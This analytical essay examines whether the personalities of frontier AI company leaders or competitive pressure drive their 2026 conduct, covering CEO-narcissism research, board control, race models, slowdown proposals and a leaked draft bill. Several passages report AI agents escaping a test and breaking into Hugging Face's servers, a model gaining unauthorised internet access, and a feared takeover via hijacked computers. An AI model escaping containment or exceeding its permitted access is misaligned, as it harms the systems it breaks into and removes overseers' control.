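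### How a leader's preferences reach the rest of the company

A chief executive usually needs other people's agreement to take a large risk. Christopher Tuggle and colleagues obtained transcripts of board meetings at 88 listed American companies between 1994 and 2015, covering 197 chief executives. They used software to judge whether the directors discussed risk-taking in positive or negative terms (Dolan 2024, *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*).

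Boards with more narcissistic chief executives spoke about it more positively, especially when the chief executive also chaired the board. A chief executive who chairs the board can set the agenda and decide who speaks. Boards that spoke more positively also spent more on risky ventures. The 88 companies were the ones with enough data from a pool of more than 1,900, so they may not be typical. A board that already wanted to take risks might also have hired a bolder chief executive and made that person chair.

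At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive. OpenAI has separated the two jobs.

Leaders also influence who works with them. Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate narcissism among 12,791 executives at 1,582 American companies. They predicted that narcissistic chief executives would bring in more narcissistic colleagues and have more turnover among their senior staff, and found substantial but incomplete support.

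If something similar happens at AI companies, a leader's deputies will tend to resemble him, so promoting one of them would be a poor test of whether incentives explain his conduct. The senior team also matters in its own right because, according to Bekos and Chari, the characteristics of the whole team predict a company's decisions better than those of the chief executive alone.

### Measuring personality from photographs and pay

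Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so most research on their narcissism relies on indirect signs. Chatterjee and Hambrick's index combined how prominently chief executives' photographs appeared in annual reports, how often press releases named them, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next best-paid executive. Other researchers have measured the size of chief executives' signatures.

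These signs plausibly reflect narcissism, but each has other possible causes. A publicity department may choose the photograph, a famous founder will appear in more press releases, and a chief executive may put himself forward more after a good year. In the last case, the company's success would have raised his score, and researchers could wrongly conclude that narcissism caused the success.

Pavlína Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová examined how much the choice of measure matters by combining 124 studies from 2007 to 2025, five of them unpublished. Honsová and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on it:

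| How researchers measured narcissism | Link with company performance |
|---|---|
| Chief executives described themselves | Often weak, sometimes negative |
| Other people rated them | Small and positive |
| Photographs, signatures and similar signs | Mixed or inconsistent |

Kubíček concluded that the available data cannot show whether narcissistic leaders help or harm their companies, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business's *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*. Honsová added that studies may contradict one another because researchers still have no measure that is both reliable and easy to use on top managers. Kraft's finding that the harms cancel the benefits is therefore less secure than the number of studies behind it suggests, because combining studies reduces random error but doesn't help if most of them measured the wrong thing.

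A weak measure can also hide a real effect. Suppose narcissism correlates at 0.3 with a certain kind of risk-taking, and an index based on photographs correlates at 0.3 with narcissism. If the index is otherwise unrelated to risk-taking, the correlation between the two will be only about 0.09. Researchers would need about 970 chief executives to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 85 if they could measure narcissism directly.

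Chatterjee and Hambrick found several links in a sample of only 111 chief executives. Their index may be much better than the one in this example, or it may have picked up something else that goes with bold decisions, such as power. A chief executive who dominates his company can probably get higher pay, a larger photograph and approval for expensive acquisitions, whether or not he is a narcissist. Some of the apparent effects of personality could therefore be effects of power.

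The index would work especially badly for AI leaders. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no equity in the restructured OpenAI, so a measure based on pay could make him look modest. A count of press mentions would make him look immodest because he is famous. Neither measure would reveal much about his personality.

Researchers in this field are often careful about judging an individual's personality. Strategic Management Society's *Why narcissistic CEOs take bigger risks when business is booming* reports that Kavusan, discussing an executive behind a series of bold acquisitions at the drinks company Moët Hennessy, said there was "no direct evidence" about the man's personality. Buying a rival or building an enormous data centre is likewise not direct evidence of a founder's personality.

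### What gives a leader room to act

Managerial discretion is how much room chief executives have to act on their own preferences, within the limits set by owners, boards, rivals and law. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea in 1987, and *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research on it. Leaders' traits should matter a lot where discretion is high and very little where it is low. Bekos and Chari cite supporting evidence that chief executives affect performance more in the United States than in Japan, and that senior managers' characteristics influence strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas.

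A leader's discretion depends first on the industry. A fast-growing market with varied products gives leaders more room, while regulation, powerful suppliers and a small number of large competitors give them less. The frontier AI market is growing quickly and nobody knows which products will succeed, but a few companies dominate it and they all need scarce chips.

A leader's options also depend on the company. Spare cash and borrowing capacity widen them, while the company's age, size, ingrained habits and heavy investment in one course of action narrow them. Wangrow and colleagues mention that Google has abundant resources but that its executives probably also have to deal with bureaucracy.

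The leader's own beliefs are the third source. People who think they control what happens to them tend to innovate more, take greater risks and copy competitors less than people who attribute events to luck or fate. A leader who is sure somebody will build AGI whatever he does will see fewer options than one who isn't, even if both have the same money and votes.

Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tested the idea of discretion itself. Most had used industry as a measure of discretion and paid less attention to the company or the leader. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because the five main companies are in the same industry but have very different owners.

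A founder who bargains for extra votes also gains more freedom to act on his preferences. If people who want control bargain harder, the companies they run will tend to be the ones where the leader's character matters most.

### Who can overrule the leaders

| Company | Who could replace the leader | Other important limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | Staff, investors and computing suppliers |
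| Anthropic | A board whose majority the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect | Roughly $800 billion in computing commitments; the votes of the other founders |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai and the board of its parent company, Alphabet | Google's budget and product plans |
| xAI | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | Staff, chips and the quality of its models |
| Meta | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | Staff, chips and the quality of its models |

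Musk and Zuckerberg have the most discretion. Each controls his company and has another source of money, so he can pursue an AI strategy that other shareholders dislike. Control doesn't guarantee results, though. Musk could order xAI to catch up with its rivals, but he still had to find the people and technology to do it.

OpenAI's leader has less formal power. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It has this power through special rights, so it doesn't need a majority of the shares. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

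The Foundation's eight listed directors include Altman, Bret Taylor, who chairs it, and Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Its safety and security committee oversees the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, which keeps him somewhat apart from the company's commercial decisions.

Most of the other directors do not have this distance, because they also direct the company they supervise. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI said that one of the seven would give up their vote there within a year.

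The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and if it kept all its shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would make them worth $1.3 trillion. If the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive additional shares. Taylor presents this financial interest as a strength because the money will pay for charitable work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. But a director who delayed a profitable model for safety's sake would reduce the Foundation's expected wealth.

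A stock market listing could add another constraint. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the filing came a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step. Public shareholders would get more information and might sue over broken promises, but they could not choose the directors if the Foundation kept its special rights.

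At Anthropic, authority is split mainly between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. The Trust can choose most of the directors, who could dismiss Amodei even if the founders objected. Amodei also needs his co-founders' support to use their special voting share. The seven founders therefore have considerable freedom as a group, but Amodei has less on his own. How far the Trust limits them depends largely on whether the trustees would be willing to oppose founders the company relies on.

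DeepMind's leader has the least formal independence. Kavukcuoglu, who has run its daily operations since Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, reports to Pichai, who reports to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half the votes at Alphabet, so Pichai doesn't have the security that Zuckerberg has at Meta.

Staff can limit a leader or free him from his board's control. When OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back, they gave him more power than the legal documents did. Employees who had joined because of safety could limit a leader who abandoned it, if enough of them were willing to leave together.

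### Where a leader's preferences matter most

A leader has the most influence over decisions that are made by a few people, depend on uncertain evidence and are hard for outsiders to check. For example, without leaving the race, a leader can influence whether a worrying test result delays a release, how much computing power safety researchers get, which executives are promoted, and whether the company supports a law that would bind it.

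He has much less influence over whether the company races at all. Anthropic has to earn enough to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. A new chief executive who wanted to pause work on larger models for two years would have to renegotiate contracts, reassure investors and persuade researchers not to leave for a competitor. Even Musk and Zuckerberg, who could survive the financial losses, would find it hard to keep their best researchers if they paused.

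The founders had more freedom at the start, when they had signed no giant contracts and could choose the company's legal structure. Lieberson and O'Connor's finding about new organisations also suggests that leaders matter most at this stage, when selection for boldness was probably strongest. Part of a founder's influence today may therefore come from commitments he made years ago, which would remain in place after he left.

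Armstrong and colleagues' race model can show roughly how much a leader's discretion matters. Suppose two teams consider losing as bad as a disaster, so both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. One team then gets a new leader with different preferences, and the other adjusts its safety level in response. In the last column, the new leader can move his team only halfway from 0.5 to the level he wants.

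| What the new leader wants | Chance of disaster with full discretion | Chance of disaster with half |
|---|---|---|
| Full precautions | 12% | 31% |
| No precautions | 93% | 69% |

A leader probably has more discretion to speed up than to slow down. A faster release can please investors, customers and employees who own shares, whereas a long delay requires their patience. If a reckless leader had full discretion and a cautious one had half, the reckless leader would add 43 percentage points to the risk, while the cautious one would remove only 19.

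## What the leaders' conduct in 2026 shows

In the autumn of 2026, several leaders of frontier AI companies asked governments to restrict them. These requests don't necessarily contradict the critics. People with a strong power motive would be expected to resist limits on their own power, but a leader who is ahead can gain from a limit that also binds his rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model can show when a request for limits is informative. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.1. The team behind considers losing as bad as a disaster. The team in front could have either of two leaders. One also considers losing as bad as a disaster, while the other wants only to avoid a disaster and doesn't care who wins. The table shows how much each leader would value four situations, from 0 (worst possible result) to 1 (best).

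| Situation | Leader who hates losing | Leader who wants only to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both teams must choose a safety level of at least 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He alone commits to 0.8, and his rival knows it | 0 | 0.7 |
| Both teams take full precautions, but he gives up his lead | 0.5 | 1 |

Without limits, as in the earlier example, the team in front can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 and still win. If a joint limit stops the rival from going below 0.8, the leading team can choose 0.9 and still win, so a leader who hates losing and one who fears only disaster want the limit equally. If the leading team commits to 0.8 alone, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is a total defeat for the leader who hates losing but a great improvement for the one who fears only disaster.

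Supporting a joint slowdown is therefore very weak evidence about the character of a leader who is ahead. Slowing down alone, or accepting terms that cost him his lead, would be much better evidence that he doesn't mind losing. Refusing to do either would be harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely believes that his rivals would misuse AI also hates to lose to them. The example also has only one rival, who can see what the leader is doing. With four rivals and a lot of secrecy, slowing down alone would achieve less.

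### The call to slow down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

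Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He was proposing the kind of joint limit that both leaders in the example would want.

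*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that Amodei should not set the pace. Musk had the opposite reason to like a slowdown, because xAI was behind and needed time to catch up. Hassabis had already handed over the daily running of DeepMind, so someone else would have to carry out a slowdown there.

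Amodei had rejected this idea before. He thinks pausing made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A leader who never intended to slow down could keep saying it was too early, so it counts slightly in Amodei's favour that he eventually said the right time had come.

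Pressure from employees could also explain the timing. By 28 July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies had signed an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Coxon's public warning came days before Amodei's essay. Researchers are scarce and can easily move to a rival, so almost anyone in Amodei's job would have wanted to show them he took their fears seriously.

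Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks the leaders' worry is sincere but mixed with self-interest. Goertzel (2026) argues in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, and that people, companies and countries become grandiose when they struggle over limited resources. He says this has happened to him more than once. On this account, the race changes the people in it and could change a newcomer too. If he is right about self-deception, even a leader's honest statements are a poor guide to their motives.

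### The proposals of 30 November

The leaders of three companies spoke out again on 30 November, within hours of one another. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a pause. He wrote that stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

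Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved, but each company would have to prove that its safeguards work before passing the next limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

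Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In their account of that day, VandeHei and Allen mention no statement from Musk or Zuckerberg, the two leaders with the most freedom to act on their own preferences.

The request for a government veto is harder to reconcile with a strong power motive than the request for a joint slowdown is. Such a law would let officials stop Amodei from training a model even if he was sure it was safe. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had worried that Musk wanted a position in which nobody could stop him in this way. But Amodei gives up little by asking for the veto, because he would lose this freedom only if Congress passed the law, which seems unlikely. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and there was still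 no new law by early December.

But two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A company that lobbied for a strict bill already in Congress would give better evidence of its intentions than one that published principles for a new bill.

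### Limits that protect whoever is ahead

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of testing and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses with many small, customised models cannot. If complying cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $20 million in revenue could not afford to comply.

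Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The size of the problem Sacks describes also depends on which developers the law covers. If it applied only to the most expensive models, most small developers would be exempt, and the rules would mainly burden companies trying to reach the frontier.

The proposals would not all protect the leading company:

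| Kind of limit | Who would pay most for it | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and audits | Small companies that the law covers | Protects all the large companies from newcomers |
| The same waiting period for everyone | Companies whose models do much of their research | Leaves the order roughly as it is |
| A cap on capability | The company in front | Lets rivals catch up |
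| A government veto | Any company whose model worries officials | Depends on who holds the power |

Of the proposals, OpenAI's cap would therefore most directly take away a leading company's advantage, unless its rivals took longer to prove their safeguards. But the measure used to set the cap could favour one company over another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

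Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. These are reasonable technical objections, and a company that wanted to avoid a cap could raise them too. Publishing the figures was a small concession because it gave rivals information about Anthropic's models.

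Cowen believes the leaders care most about winning, and he doesn't think regulatory capture explains their behaviour. If he is right about their motive, they should accept almost any limit that leaves them ahead and criticise limits that don't. Kaplan's reply fits that prediction only loosely, since he offered to help with the measure he criticised.

### What the companies did without a law

In September, Sacks objected that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei answers that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. That explains why the companies could not easily agree on a joint limit, but each could still slow down by itself.

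Anthropic did so to some extent. Amodei confirmed in November that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by six weeks. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators. A six-week delay puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks, and a leader who cared only about winning would have avoided it unless he had another reason, such as keeping his staff. But six weeks is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said the world could use.

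OpenAI stopped for less time, with two pauses that add up to less than four weeks. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access and built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

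Both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. A chief executive who wanted above all to win might also stop for eleven days to repair a failed system, because another escape could drive away customers or lead the government to intervene. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's leaders will accept some delay for safety, but not that they would accept falling behind. Anthropic's delay is probably somewhat better evidence of restraint, although Anthropic had also had accidents and, according to VandeHei and Allen, some employees at both companies wanted to stop training new models altogether.

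Many of these employees believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Holding back a finished model costs a company revenue, but it does not necessarily slow the race, because researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict this internal use, so it would slow the race more than a promise not to release the model to customers.

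Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, even though Hassabis had supported the September call. Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic influence its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic makes such sacrifices only sometimes and is still racing towards superintelligence.

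Cowen observed that spending on computing power kept growing, but he did so only five days after Amodei's first essay, and companies plan data centres years ahead. Continued spending a year later would be stronger evidence, although companies could also need the chips to serve customers or run safety tests.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated privately

What a company asks for in private can be better evidence than what its leader publishes, because it has less reason to impress the public. On 16 October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Hashim argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act:

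- Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Companies could therefore shop for the cheapest and least demanding one.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.
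- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The hijacked network that Amodei had warned about could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, more than a hundred times the threshold. But he thought the danger was 6 to 12 months away, so the government might have struggled to prove to a court that it was imminent.

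Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on AI that escapes containment or automates AI research. He saw the bill as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. The head of any company in that position could have the same motive.

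Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a translation of policy ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thought members of Congress would treat the draft as what Anthropic was asking for.

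Amodei's November essay contradicted parts of the draft. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. On 7 December he said that he had not read the leaked text and that his team had gone beyond its task after some congressional offices asked for legislative language, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

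If that is what happened, the draft is poor evidence about Amodei's character. It would show that a company's staff can protect its interests without instructions from the top, as the competitive-pressure explanation would predict. Critics can fairly reply that someone who asks the public to trust his judgement should know what his company is asking Congress for. His improved position also came after the backlash, so it isn't clear whether he changed his mind or had never agreed with the draft. The text that Anthropic supports next will be better evidence than either essay.

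### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The plans for embedded evaluators depend on employees being able to talk to the evaluators. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least one dismissal involved contact with outside evaluators.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company did not explain exactly what they had done.

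The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

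If the researchers are right, OpenAI removed cautious people who had wanted to stay, and its remaining staff will be less likely to challenge its leaders. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of rule that almost any company with valuable secrets has. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for safety reasons. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see what the three shared and which policies OpenAI says they broke.

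Even if the researchers' version is true, it would not reveal much about Altman personally, because Chan does not report who decided to dismiss them. It would be better evidence of how OpenAI treats outside scrutiny when it becomes inconvenient. Seven weeks later, Altman and Brockman proposed that every company be required to prove its safeguards before building more capable AI. Outsiders will have more reason to trust such proof if people who know about a company's failures can describe them without losing their jobs.
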